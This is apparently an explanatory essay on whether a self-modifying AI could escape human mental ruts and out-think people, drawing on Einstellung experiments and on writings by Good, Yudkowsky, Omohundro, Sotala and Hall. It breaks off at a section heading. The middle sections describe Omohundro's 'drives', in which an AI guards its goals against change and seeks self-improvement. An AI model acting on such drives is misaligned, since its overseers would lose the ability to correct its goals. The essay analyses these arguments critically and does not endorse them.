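# Could a self-modifying machine escape human mental ruts and out-simulate people?

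## What the claim says, and what a mental rut is

A self-modifying machine is a computer system that can change its own code or training, or build a changed successor. The idea goes back at least to 1965. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, the statistician Irving John Good wrote that year of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would rapidly improve itself once it became sophisticated enough. People who expect such machines often say they would have two advantages over the human mind. A machine that knows how it works could redesign itself to escape habits of thought that hold people back. It could also run through far more of the possible outcomes of an action than a person can in the same time.

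Both claims compare machines with people, so the evidence starts in psychology, with mental ruts. A mental rut is a habit of thought that keeps producing a familiar solution when a better one is available. Psychologists call this mistake mental set or the Einstellung effect.

### The two arguments

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, makes both claims while surveying the ways in which a mind running on a computer might outdo a biological one. A digital mind with access to its source code could directly change the way it thinks, Sotala writes, and it might edit the rules of thumb that lead people astray. In steps, the argument about ruts goes like this:

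1. Habits of thought trap people.
2. The trap lies in how the human mind is built, so people cannot simply decide to leave it.
3. A machine could inspect its own build and change it.
4. The change would remove the trap, and would not put another in its place.

The conclusion needs all four steps. Sotala adds a condition to the step about inspection, that the mind has to understand its own architecture well enough to know which modifications are sensible. The last step is separate from the one before it, since a system could succeed in changing itself and still end up with a new bad habit.

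The argument about outcomes is shorter:

1. Better choices come from considering more of the possible outcomes.
2. Machines can consider more of them, sooner.

*Simulation* means working out, in a head or in a computer, what would follow from an action without taking it. It relies on a *world model*, an internal description of how things behave. For a driver thinking about overtaking, the model might include how fast the cars are going, how the road bends and what other drivers tend to do. *Search* means generating candidate actions, or sequences of actions, evaluating them and choosing one. A driver who imagines overtaking now, overtaking after the bend and staying put has searched three candidates.

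"Sooner" can also refer to either serial or parallel speed. Serial speed is how fast one chain of steps runs. In Sotala's example, a mind with twice the serial power of a brain might experience two seconds for each one of ours. Parallel speed is how many chains run at once, so increasing it lets a mind follow more trains of thought without finishing any one of them earlier. Either way, the argument rests on the assumption that the extra simulations are accurate enough to be useful.

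The two arguments don't depend on each other. An ordinary chess program searches a vast number of positions but cannot change its own code. A machine that rewrote its way of thinking might run no faster than before.

### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published the experiment behind most later work on ruts. He asked people to measure out an amount of water with three jars, A, B and C, which they could fill and empty as often as they liked but always had to fill to the top. In the example from Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, pour off enough to fill A once, which leaves 106, and then enough to fill C twice, which leaves 100. This rule can be written as B − A − 2C.

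Luchins gave people several problems in a row that this rule solved. He then gave them a problem such as jars of 23, 49 and 3 with a target of 20. The rule still works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but so does A − C (23 − 3 = 20), which takes one pouring instead of three. Finally, he gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 with a target of 25. Here the practised rule gives 42, and only A − C works.

According to *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), over 80 percent of the participants missed the short method on the problems that either method could solve, and 64 percent failed the last problem. In a control group that had skipped the training problems, only 5 percent failed it.

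A computer can search this puzzle completely. If each jar may count anywhere from minus two to plus two times, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sums to check. For the jars of 23, 49 and 3, exactly two of those sums come to 20, the long rule and the short one. A program that checks all 125 will find the short rule without any ability to modify itself. Plain search is therefore enough to get a machine out of the rut in a problem this small, and the argument about redesign isn't needed, but few problems outside a laboratory are this small.

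The strength of a mental rut depends a good deal on practice. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 training problems each before the test.

| Training problems | Used the short way on both of the first two problems that allowed either | Solved the problem that allowed only the short way |
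|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 95% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 75% |
| 40 | 7% | 43% |

The groups averaged 13 or 14 students, so no single figure deserves much weight. One training problem was enough to make most students overlook the shortcut, but outright failure became common only after 20 or 40. After five training problems, about the number Luchins used, every student in this study solved the last problem, which most of Luchins's participants had failed. Overlooking a better method looks like the dependable finding, and failing to find the only method that works is rarer.

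Missing the shortcut may also not be a mistake. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, a master's thesis at McGill University, points out that someone who knows the long rule by heart can apply it in a few seconds, so looking for a shorter one would probably take longer. Habit does make people faster. Crooks and McNeil's students took about 32 seconds on their last training problem if they had done only one, and 18 seconds if they had done 40. But the objection doesn't apply to the final problem, where the long rule gives the wrong amount.

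A warning can help some people out of a mental rut. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), a blog post on the monograph, Luchins told some subjects "Don't be blind", and more than half of them then found the short solution (in that case adding two jars, A + C). But Luchins and his co-author E. H. Luchins wrote in 1950, in an abstract that Psychology Software Tools reproduces, that the measures tried until then to prevent or weaken the effect had on the whole been quite ineffective. They then tried using real jars and real fluid, and Shulman reports that this did not help much either.

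The claim assumes that mental ruts come from how people are built. By Shulman's account, Luchins disagreed, blaming special factors in the situation rather than a fundamental human tendency. Several experiments in Shulman's review fit that view, finding that time pressure, frustration and threats to self-esteem made people cling harder to the old method. But Shulman's own experiment with ten rats points the other way. After the rats had learned a short path to food, Shulman used a harness to force them along a zigzag path about fifty times. When they were free to choose again, they largely kept to the zigzag. If rats do this too, the cause can hardly be school arithmetic or a wish to please the experimenter. Each rut probably comes from experience, while the readiness to form ruts is innate. The premise is therefore half right, since a change of circumstances or a blunt warning frees many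 people without any redesign.

### Chess masters and the move they already know

Bilalić and colleagues note that students with ten minutes of jar practice are not experts. Real expertise might protect people from mental ruts, so they tested chess players, whose strength is known precisely from their results against each other. The rating scale they used has an average of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200 points.

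The players had to find the shortest win for White in a chess position. One win was a "smothered mate", in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. It took five moves, and every good player knows the pattern. The other win took three moves and was less familiar. All the players quickly saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Those who didn't find the three-move win got a second position, identical except that one black bishop stood on a different square, which prevented the smothered mate but still allowed the three-move win.

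In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report that International Masters, who are five standard deviations above the average player, found the short win 50 percent of the time when the familiar one was also available. Masters found it 18 percent of the time and Candidate Masters never did. With the familiar win removed, all of them found it. Weaker players saw only this second position. Those one class below Candidate Master found the win 63 percent of the time, those two classes below found it 13 percent of the time, and average players never did. By matching the two sets of figures, Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of a familiar solution lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap so large that the stronger player almost never loses.

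In the same figures, half of the International Masters escaped the rut, and the effect was smaller for more skilled players. People can therefore escape some ruts by learning more, without any change to the brain's design.

To find out why the others failed, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, recorded eye movements. They showed each of two new groups of Candidate Masters one of the two positions and measured how long the players looked at the squares that mattered for each solution. Nobody whose position contained both wins found the shorter one, while everybody in the other group did. The players who failed said they had looked for alternatives after spotting the smothered mate, but they had kept looking at its squares and spent little time on those needed for the shorter win. The researchers' explanation is that the first idea steers attention toward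 whatever fits it, so the search for something else keeps collecting evidence for the first idea.

The effect has limits. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, also tracked players' eye movements and found the same pull toward the familiar move. But when that move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it and gradually looked elsewhere. A rut seems to be strongest when the familiar answer is good enough that nothing looks wrong with it.

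In an older chess experiment by Pertti Saariluoma, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, practice replaced one rut with another. After four problems solvable by smothered mate, 12 players got a position that also had two shorter wins, and 10 of them missed both. Saariluoma then gave half the players practice in one of the shorter wins and half in the other. When the position came back, each group used the win it had just practised and overlooked the other one.

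### Why people cannot see what steers them

The Candidate Masters believed what they said about their own search, but they were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that such mistakes are common. They reviewed experiments in which researchers had arranged the cause of a person's response and could compare it with the person's own explanation.

In Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie their ends together. Most people could not discover the hardest solution, which was to hang a weight on one cord and set it swinging. After some minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he walked around the room, and people typically found the answer within 45 seconds. When asked how they had found it, they said things like "It just dawned on me", and one psychology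 professor described images of monkeys swinging from trees. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Maier also showed some people a useless clue, a weight twirling on a cord, before giving them the real one. All of them credited the useless clue and denied that the real one had played any part.

In another study, by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people took electric shocks of rising strength. The experimenters first gave some of them a dummy pill and said it would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. This group accepted four times as much current as the others, presumably because they put their symptoms down to the pill. Only 3 of 12 reported any such thought. One man gave a typical answer, that building radios as a boy might have got him used to shocks.

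Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people report the causes of their choices by consulting a general theory of what causes such responses, not by observing the process that led to the choice. Their reports are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. On a strict definition, an introspective report must be caused by the internal state it describes, so even the correct reports would not count as introspection.

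Their best-known case is also the one in dispute. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe how passers-by compared articles of clothing in a row and heavily favoured the one furthest to the right. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers asked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that the sceptics who build on this study have misidentified what introspection is supposed to be about. Someone can know their reason for liking a pair of stockings without knowing every influence on the liking. But the argument about ruts requires only the weaker point that people often fail to notice what is steering them, and Maier's decoy clue and the chess players' eyes support that independently of the clothing study. People who don't notice what is steering them have little to work with when they try to repair a habit.

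### Three ways for a machine to change itself

A machine might be better placed, depending on what it can change. Most current AI systems of the kind in question are large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on their *weights*, numbers that training sets through many small adjustments. A language model (a network that learns from text and produces text) usually runs inside a *scaffold*, an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. "Self-modification" can mean changing the weights, changing the scaffold or building a new system.

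**Changing the scaffold.** Machines can already do this. A scaffold is ordinary code, and Scientific American describes OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code working on their own for an hour or more, writing or updating code. This is the shallowest change because it leaves the weights, and any habits stored in them, as they were, although a better scaffold might help the machine avoid those habits.

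**Changing the weights.** Systems that change their own weights through their own activity have existed for years. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, learned without any human games. It played itself millions of times and within days could beat the earlier versions that had beaten the best human players. The results of this play changed its weights through a learning procedure that people had written. The argument about ruts concerns a machine that reads its own weights, finds a fault and chooses a repair, which AlphaGo Zero did not do.

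**Training a successor.** Here a system helps to design and train the next one, which may differ from it in every way, including its architecture. This exists in part. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in October 2025 that the field had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" but not yet self-improving AI. According to a Scientific American article from some months later, humans still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. That description will date quickly, and the part to watch is who makes that last decision. A successor can be free of its predecessor's ruts, but if the predecessor also judges which candidate is better, a rut in its judgement can affect the choice.

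## The case that a machine could redesign itself and think through more futures

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a self-modifying machine while answering critics who held that a machine could never be the subject of its own thought. He replied that a machine solving an equation has that equation as its subject, and that a machine could be its own subject in the same sense. It might help to write its own programs, or predict the effects of changes to its structure. It could also observe the results of its own behaviour and change its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. Turing regarded these as possibilities of the near future.

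Trying an alteration and watching what happens takes much less understanding of a machine than predicting the alteration's effect. Turing's plan for building a thinking machine used both methods. He proposed to write a simple "child" program, teach it, see how well it learned and then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because mutations are random, whereas an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

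In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The ability to design better machines follows from his definition, but an explosion would also require each new machine to find enough left to improve.

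### What natural selection left undone

Good's argument would matter little if the human brain were already close to the best possible design. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argues that this would be an astonishing coincidence, since people are the first species clever enough to ask the question. He expects room for improvement because of how the brain arose.

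Yudkowsky treats natural selection as a designer with no intelligence. It makes small random changes, tests whole organisms and cannot plan ahead. It works because it runs for a very long time, but it can hardly ever make two changes that help together and do harm separately. His example is the genetic code, which spells out proteins in three-letter words of DNA and has 64 possible words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving a spare word to a new amino acid would widen the range of possible proteins, but it would also alter existing proteins wherever that word occurs, and the organism would die unless millions of other changes happened at once. Programmers routinely make coordinated changes of this kind. Yudkowsky writes that "Evolution never refactors its code", where refactoring means reorganising a program without changing what it does.

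Deliberate thought evolved after the rest of the mind, so the older parts give it few controls. Yudkowsky puts the age of modern humans at 50,000 to 100,000 years, long enough for selection to strengthen or weaken existing tendencies but not to build complicated new machinery. People can think about their thoughts, but they cannot observe their neurons, how a memory forms, how one thought leads to the next or how their attention divides itself. The chess players, for example, kept looking at the squares of the smothered mate while believing that they were looking elsewhere.

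This account explains why people have trouble seeing their own mental ruts. It gives less reason to think a better-organised mind would have none, because habits that save time are useful to any mind with limited time.

Yudkowsky grants people several advantages, including a flexible general intelligence that the computers of 2002 lacked and years of experience of the world. He thought the brain had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of the day, and that nerve cells had built-in support for recognising patterns, which a computer might need a lot of computing power to imitate. That last point is weaker now that neural networks routinely recognise patterns. Evolution had probably also refined the simpler parts of the brain more than a team of programmers could. The human mind also has a long record of working, although Yudkowsky adds that this makes it old software, not necessarily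 good.

Against these he sets the advantages that a mind of a different design might have. Several of them bear on ruts:

- **Better introspection.** A machine could have access to processes that people cannot observe, such as the forming of a concept or the strengthening of a skill, and could act on what it found there.
- **A sense for code.** Human programmers work on code through abstract reasoning, and Yudkowsky compares them to blind painters. A machine might perceive the structure of a program as directly as people perceive a face.
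- **Freedom from outdated drives.** Some human tendencies helped our ancestors to reproduce but now get in the way of what people want. If people could edit their own source code, Yudkowsky writes, they would put a volume control on boredom at tax time.

Other advantages could let a machine think through more. It could add hardware. Over some five million years, the front part of our ancestors' brains grew about sixfold relative to other primates. Yudkowsky estimated that computers, then doubling in power every 18 months, would achieve a sixfold increase in 3.9 years. A machine could also move processing power from one part of its mind to another, which brains do poorly, and it could write ordinary programs into its own thinking. Yudkowsky imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov writing search programs that fed straight into his intuitive view of the board. A machine could also run several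 threads of thought for different points of view. That might help with ruts too, if the second thread did not start from the first one's idea.

Yudkowsky also lists advantages that ordinary computer programs already have over people. They repeat a task without boredom, work through long calculations without distraction and take simple steps very fast, and their programmers can change any part of them. He warns that these advantages may not carry over to a real artificial intelligence. In present systems, the ability to change any part applies to the scaffold but much less to the weights, which are far harder to read.

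He then asks what happens when a system's improvements make it better at improving itself. In human culture, knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brains that do the work have stayed about the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement, as opposed to strong self-improvement, in which the improver gets better too. Turing had raised a similar question using the example of an atomic pile, in which an arriving neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away if the pile is small and keeps growing if it is large enough. If each improvement makes *r* further improvements possible on average, and *r* is less than 1, a single improvement leads to an average of 1/(1 − *r*) improvements in total, counting itself. That is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is greater than 1, the chain can go on growing.

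Nobody knew the value of *r*, and Yudkowsky says he had no idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin. He expected a young system to understand only small parts of itself, and only where its programmers had supplied a simple measure of success. At that stage, the programmers would do nearly all the work.

### Why a system would repair flaws in advance

A system that can repair a flaw also needs a reason to do so. Steve Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) tries to supply one. It considers any system that has a goal and chooses the actions most likely to achieve it. Self-improvement is an unusually useful action for such a system because it helps with everything the system does afterwards. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Self-Aware Systems, the company Omohundro founded, compares the resources spent once on an improvement with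 its benefits over the system's whole lifetime. For example, a machine that spends a month making itself 1 percent faster makes up the lost month after about 100 months, so the improvement is worthwhile if the machine expects to run for ten years but not if it expects to run for five.

Omohundro told a workshop in 2007 that "Evolution only fixes the bugs that are currently being exploited." His example is a male bird that, when he was younger, mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of the family car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. The bird's ancestors had never met such bumpers. If they had lived among many of them, birds that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring and the habit would have disappeared. Omohundro thinks competition between businesses works the same way, because rivals take advantage only of the mistakes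 they have found. But a system that plans for its whole future, he argues, has reason to look for flaws that nothing has exposed yet.

He defines a vulnerability as something that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by its own standards. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever, approving of each trip but gaining nothing. Other vulnerabilities involve bets that the victim willingly accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss.

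A theorem from economics connects these cases. If a system has no such vulnerabilities, it must behave as though it gave every outcome *o* a score *u*(*o*), called its utility, and chose the action *a* with the highest expected score:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Here *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability the system assigns to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems, whatever their original design, will move toward this pattern as they remove their vulnerabilities.

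He adds the condition that removing a flaw must not take too many resources. The long rule in Luchins's water-jar problems wastes a few pourings on an unusual kind of puzzle. A machine that compared the resources needed to remove a habit with what the habit wasted might well leave this one alone and remove only the more wasteful ones. This weaker claim is easier to believe than the popular one, that the machine would escape ruts altogether.

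A system that can rewrite the rest of itself still has reason to keep its goals unchanged, because a future self with different goals would work toward something its present self does not value. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) compares this to a person who is thinking of trying crack. The future addict might be blissful, but the person deciding today can see that life as terrible and refuse. The paper lists the protection of goals among several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

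Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives three odd cases in which a system would change its goals. The goal might refer to itself, as when a system values only the time its stored goal is zero. The goal might take up so much storage that deleting the unused parts is worthwhile. Or the system might gain from adding a desire for revenge and showing it to its opponents, so that they believe its threats.

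The argument assumes that the system has goals definite enough to consult. Omohundro recognises that builders may leave the goals buried in a complicated algorithm, and he expects an advanced system to work out what they are and state them clearly before it changes itself. But a system might pursue one thing in some situations and a conflicting thing in others. It could remove the conflict in several ways, each leaving it with different goals, and the theorem does not determine which to choose. The system would also have to foresee whether changing another part of itself would disturb its goals, which again requires understanding.

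Keeping goals fixed also limits how far self-modification can remove ruts. Omohundro counts the bird's behaviour as a flaw partly because it produced no extra offspring, but that is natural selection's standard, and by the bird's own standard driving off a rival was worth the effort. Similarly, if a machine's rut lay in its goals, such as a built-in preference for familiar kinds of solution, it would judge every proposed repair by that preference and reject it.

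Scholars disagree about how far Omohundro's conclusions hold. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, describes his case as intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and tries to put it on a formal footing. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib disputes the drive toward self-improvement itself. He also notes that talk of what an AI "wants" can be a metaphor for how a system behaves when it takes complex actions to maximise some objective. The arguments on both sides work on that reading.

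### Editing habits, building modules and testing copies

Sotala describes specific ways a digital mind could use these general advantages to modify itself. The most direct way out of a rut is to edit its own heuristics, the rules of thumb that produce quick answers. People who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, when asked how much a company will have grown in five years, they may answer based on how fast it has grown so far. That usually works, but it ignores any reason the growth might stop. People can correct for this by thinking the matter through, but they have to remember to do it each time. A digital mind might change the rule itself so that it always checked the quick answer before accepting it.

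A machine might overcome some mental habits without editing itself. Sotala cites research in which people with higher general intelligence were less prone to overconfidence and to hindsight bias (the feeling, after an event, that one had known it would happen). This suggests that limited computing capacity causes at least part of these biases, in which case more hardware would reduce them. But the research compares people with one another, so it only weakly supports predictions about machines.

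A digital mind could also design new mental modules, each specialised in one kind of information. Specialised methods are efficient because they exploit regularities that a general method has to ignore. Sotala uses Yudkowsky's example of a sense for code. Two programs can compute the same sequence of numbers, one by calling itself repeatedly and the other by counting upward in a loop. They look different, and a human reader has to think to see that they do the same job. A mind with a module for code would perceive them as the same, as human vision perceives a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light. Improving the module that designs modules would help most, because every later module would benefit.

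Sotala illustrates the value of better methods with figures from a report to the US president. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on a standard production-planning problem improved by a factor of about 43 million. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. The figures show how much room for improvement there was in that problem, but people found those algorithms, so the gains are not evidence that a machine could have found them by examining itself.

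Testing changes on copies requires the least understanding, because a digital mind would not need to know why a modification worked. It could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, modify each one differently, test them over a long period and delete those that had not improved. If only one modification in a thousand helped, the chance that at least one copy carried a helpful change would be 63 percent with 1,000 copies and over 99 percent with 5,000.

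Recognising the good copy is a separate problem. If a test wrongly passes 1 percent of useless changes, among 1,000 copies it will pass about ten useless ones along with the one good copy. A second, independent test with the same error rate would leave an average of 0.1 useless ones. Selection therefore depends on good tests that take few resources to repeat and that measure what the mind needs.

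This is the hardest version of the redesign argument to refute. Most doubts about self-modification are about whether a machine could understand itself, and they are reasonable given how poorly people explain their own behaviour. But they have little force against selection, because natural selection produced the human brain without understanding anything. Sotala similarly argues that if no one can work out a mind's overall behaviour from the interactions of its small parts, progress would be slower, but a system could still explore designs close to its own. To defeat the argument, a critic would have to show that helpful changes are too rare for the number of trials a machine can run, or that the available tests pick the wrong copies.

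Selection also has the weakness that Yudkowsky found in evolution. If each copy differs by one small change, selection can't make improvements that require several changes at once, and it can get stuck with a design that no single change improves. A mind that understood itself could propose all the necessary changes together. Copying can therefore produce modest improvements without insight, but a thorough redesign probably requires some.

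Not every change leaves a mind better able to notice the next problem. Sotala gives the example of a person whose mind runs on a computer and who, to escape the stress of friends dying, edits it to believe they are still alive. The person may then no longer want to correct the belief, which would make it worse than an ordinary rut. As safeguards, Sotala mentions testing copies intensively and proving mathematically that a change leaves the mind's goals intact.

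Sotala's argument requires minds that are easy to understand and modify, and several of the advantages shrink to the extent that they are not. An artificial mind built to be understood and modified might read its own design documents. A human mind copied into a computer would be harder to work on, especially if nobody yet understood the brain. Sotala also asks whether general intelligence rests on a compact theory or on a large collection of special tricks. If it rests on special tricks, each repair might fix only one of them, and improvement would be slow.

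### What speed adds

Omohundro's account of rational choice is the fullest version of the simulation claim. Before choosing, the system works out the later consequences of each action available to it, and afterwards it corrects its world model using what actually happened. He remarks that nearly every task in artificial intelligence would be easy with unlimited computing. To recognise what a picture shows, for example, a program could feed every possible scene into graphics software until one produced the picture. Because real computing is limited, the claim depends on how much faster machines are than people.

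Turing estimated that the parts of a 1950 machine that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than the cells did. Yudkowsky compared neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with chips that carry out billions of steps in a row. At two billion steps a second, a chip takes ten million steps for each firing of a neuron. But a brain does an enormous number of things at once, so a machine may need many steps to do what the brain does in one. Yudkowsky therefore expected the largest gains in simple, routine deliberation.

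Serial speed is worth more than the same amount of parallel speed because a fast serial machine can take turns among many chains of thought, whereas many slow processors cannot always combine to finish one chain sooner. A driver who wants to know what happens after the oncoming car brakes has to settle whether it brakes first. Sotala uses Amdahl's law to show the effect. If a fraction *f* of a task can be split among *n* processors, the task runs faster by a factor of

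1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

If 90 percent of a task can be divided among processors, 1,000 processors make it about 9.9 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than ten times faster. Sotala adds that extra processors can still let a machine handle a larger version of the problem in the same time. For simulation, that would mean considering more possibilities or describing each in more detail.

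Sotala estimates that a mind with a 10 percent advantage in serial speed would gain more than a month of extra thinking in a year. The advantage would grow in a "speed explosion", in which researchers running on computers design faster computers, move onto them and do the next round of research sooner. Sotala traces this idea to Ray Solomonoff in 1985, Yudkowsky in 1996 and the philosopher David Chalmers in 2010.

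Suppose a machine designs its own successors, and each doubling of speed takes two years of thought at human speed. The first round then takes two years, the next takes one and the one after that takes six months, so the total never exceeds four years. Sotala points out that the process would run into bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to build the computers. If building always takes three months a round, ten rounds take about six and a half years instead of four and make the machine about 1,000 times faster. After that, its speed doubles roughly every three months, which is very fast but no longer explosive. The assumption about thought matters even more. If each round needed twice as much thinking as the one before, every round would take two years and there would be no acceleration.

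The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term *speed superintelligence* for a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. The term covers the idea that a machine could think through more futures than people can, but not the idea that it could redesign itself. At 1,000 times human speed, an eight-hour day would contain 8,000 hours of thinking, or about four years of full-time work. Such a mind could consider a thousand plans in the time a person takes to consider one.

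Speed alone doesn't improve the world model that those plans rely on, and a fast mind still has to wait for new information from the world. Sotala addresses this problem in a 2017 passage that Alexey Turchin quotes in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, concluding that the limits to prediction are real but that AI could probably still improve substantially on human intelligence. Extra speed doesn't remove ruts either, since a faster copy of one of the Candidate Masters could keep studying the squares of the smothered mate for years of subjective time.

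## The case that the advantages are smaller than they look

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that many of the habits of thought that the case for redesign treats as defects are good methods. A simple rule of thumb, they say, can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, even when the extra information and computing take no effort. A machine that got rid of all its shortcuts might therefore think worse.

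### When a shortcut beats a fuller method

One of their examples is a quiz question: which of two cities has more inhabitants? Whoever answers it knows some yes-or-no facts, or cues, about each city, such as whether it has a soccer team in the top league. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, gives every cue a weight and adds them all up. A rule called take-the-best does much less:

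1. Put the cues in order of validity, which is the number of correct answers a cue gives divided by the number of pairs on which it gives any answer.
2. Go down the list until one city has the cue and the other lacks it.
3. Choose the city that has it, and ignore the rest of the list.

Take-the-best was more accurate than regression, both on the cities and on average over 20 prediction problems from fields such as psychology, biology and economics, though Gigerenzer's group had expected it to be slightly less accurate. It used 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for regression. When the researchers described the test in talks, experienced decision theorists consistently guessed that take-the-best would be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than regression.

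Regression did fit the data it was trained on more closely, but a closer fit can come with worse predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton took London's daily temperatures for 2000, drew random samples of 30 days and fitted curves to them. The simplest curve was a straight line, and each step up in complexity (a higher "degree") allowed one more bend. More complex curves fitted the 30 sampled days more closely, but the error on other days shrank only up to degree 4 and then grew. A very flexible curve will bend to fit one unusually warm day, which doesn't help predict temperatures on other days.

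The statistical explanation splits the error of a prediction into three parts:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

If you fit a curve to each of many samples, *bias* is the gap between the average of those curves and the truth, *variance* is how widely the curves scatter around their average, and *noise* is the part that no method can predict. Gigerenzer and Brighton invented a place whose true temperatures followed a degree-3 curve. A degree-2 curve is biased here because it cannot match that shape. It still predicted better than an unbiased degree-10 curve, because the noise in the 30 readings distorted it less.

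Any person or machine that learns from few examples must rule out most patterns in advance to keep variance low, and sometimes the right pattern will be among those ruled out. On this view, a mental rut is a reasonable assumption that turned out to be wrong.

Lack of time is another reason to ignore most possibilities. Luchins's three jars allowed only 125 sums, few enough to check. With 30 jars there would be 5³⁰ sums, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 30,000 years. A mind of any design would have to skip nearly all of them, and its method of choosing which to skip would sometimes rule out the answer.

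This argument is weaker against machines than against people, because ignoring information tends to help less as examples accumulate. Variance shrinks, and a method that uses more of the information can overtake a simple one. Gigerenzer and Brighton also describe an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias and still lost to a version that ordered the cues more carefully. A machine with far more experience than any person could therefore rely on fewer shortcuts, or keep many and learn which works where by testing them on cases it had set aside. Both approaches need data, so the machine would gain least in situations that are new to everyone.

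Statistical reasoning doesn't justify what Luchins's subjects did either. A water-jar problem contains no noise, so the long rule's only advantage is that it saves time. On the last problem, a few subtractions would have shown that the answer was wrong. A machine that kept the rule but always checked the result would have lost almost nothing.

### The bootstrap fallacy

Researchers have wanted self-improving programs since the beginning of artificial intelligence. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the field to study. According to Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007), attempts at self-improvement failed consistently over the next half-century. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area fixed in advance, and the more general programs "learned" only when people programmed them. Genetic programming, which breeds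 programs by variation and selection, could not produce programs beyond a certain complexity. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, one of the programs that came closest to improving itself, also stopped making progress. Many researchers concluded that no machine could improve itself without limit, and called the belief that one could the "bootstrap fallacy".

Hall gives two further arguments for this view. The first is that the learners we know of level off. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a ceiling, and chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI however long they work on it. People learn a great deal in childhood and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. The second is that a stronger inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some conclusions over others, makes learning faster but limits what can be learned. It also makes the learner more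 likely to get stuck where every small change is for the worse. A self-improving program needs a strong bias to make progress, but the same bias may stop it from improving further.

If a human-level AI could build another human-level AI, which then built a third, the chain might go on forever without any improvement. Hall calls the level of ability at which a program could improve itself without limit *universality*, and asks whether such a level exists.

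Hall's answer is yes. The systems that failed may all have been below that level, so their failures cannot show that it doesn't exist. By the same reasoning, evolution, which also searches and builds on what it finds, should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example. An individual scientist has a limited memory and a limited life, and may become too set in one way of thinking to make the next advance. A maverick such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, can still work against the orthodoxy and eventually change the field. Different people have different biases, and over time the community finds one that fits the facts.

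Hall concludes from this that open-ended self-improvement requires a community of minds, each at the level of a research scientist, which Hall puts at an IQ of about 140. Hall suggests that a very fast machine with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done.

The IQ figure deserves little weight, since Hall admits that the tests don't measure the ability to innovate. The need for a community matters more for mental ruts, because it implies that people escape them by disagreeing with others who have different habits. A thousand identical copies of one machine would share the same habits, so somebody would have to make them differ, as in Sotala's scheme for testing modified copies. Hall also expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, because programs that wrote programs were poor at the time. Language models became useful programmers early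 on, which removes one of the obstacles on Hall's list.

### Good ideas become harder to find

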